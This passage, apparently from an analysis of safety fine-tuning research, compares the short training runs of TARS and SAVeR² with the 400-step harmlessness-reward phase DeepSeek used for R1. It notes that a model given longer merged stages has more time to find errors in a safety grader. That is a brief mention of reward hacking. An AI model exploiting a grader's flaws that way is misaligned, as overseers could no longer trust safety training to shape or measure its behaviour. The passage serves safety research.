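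The runs were also short. TARS trained for about 190 steps and the smaller SAVeR² models for at most 160, less than half of the 400 steps in which DeepSeek applied its harmlessness reward to R1. The academic results are therefore most relevant to a brief safety phase like R1's. They are much less relevant to merged stages that last thousands of steps, where a model has far more time to find the errors in a safety grader.
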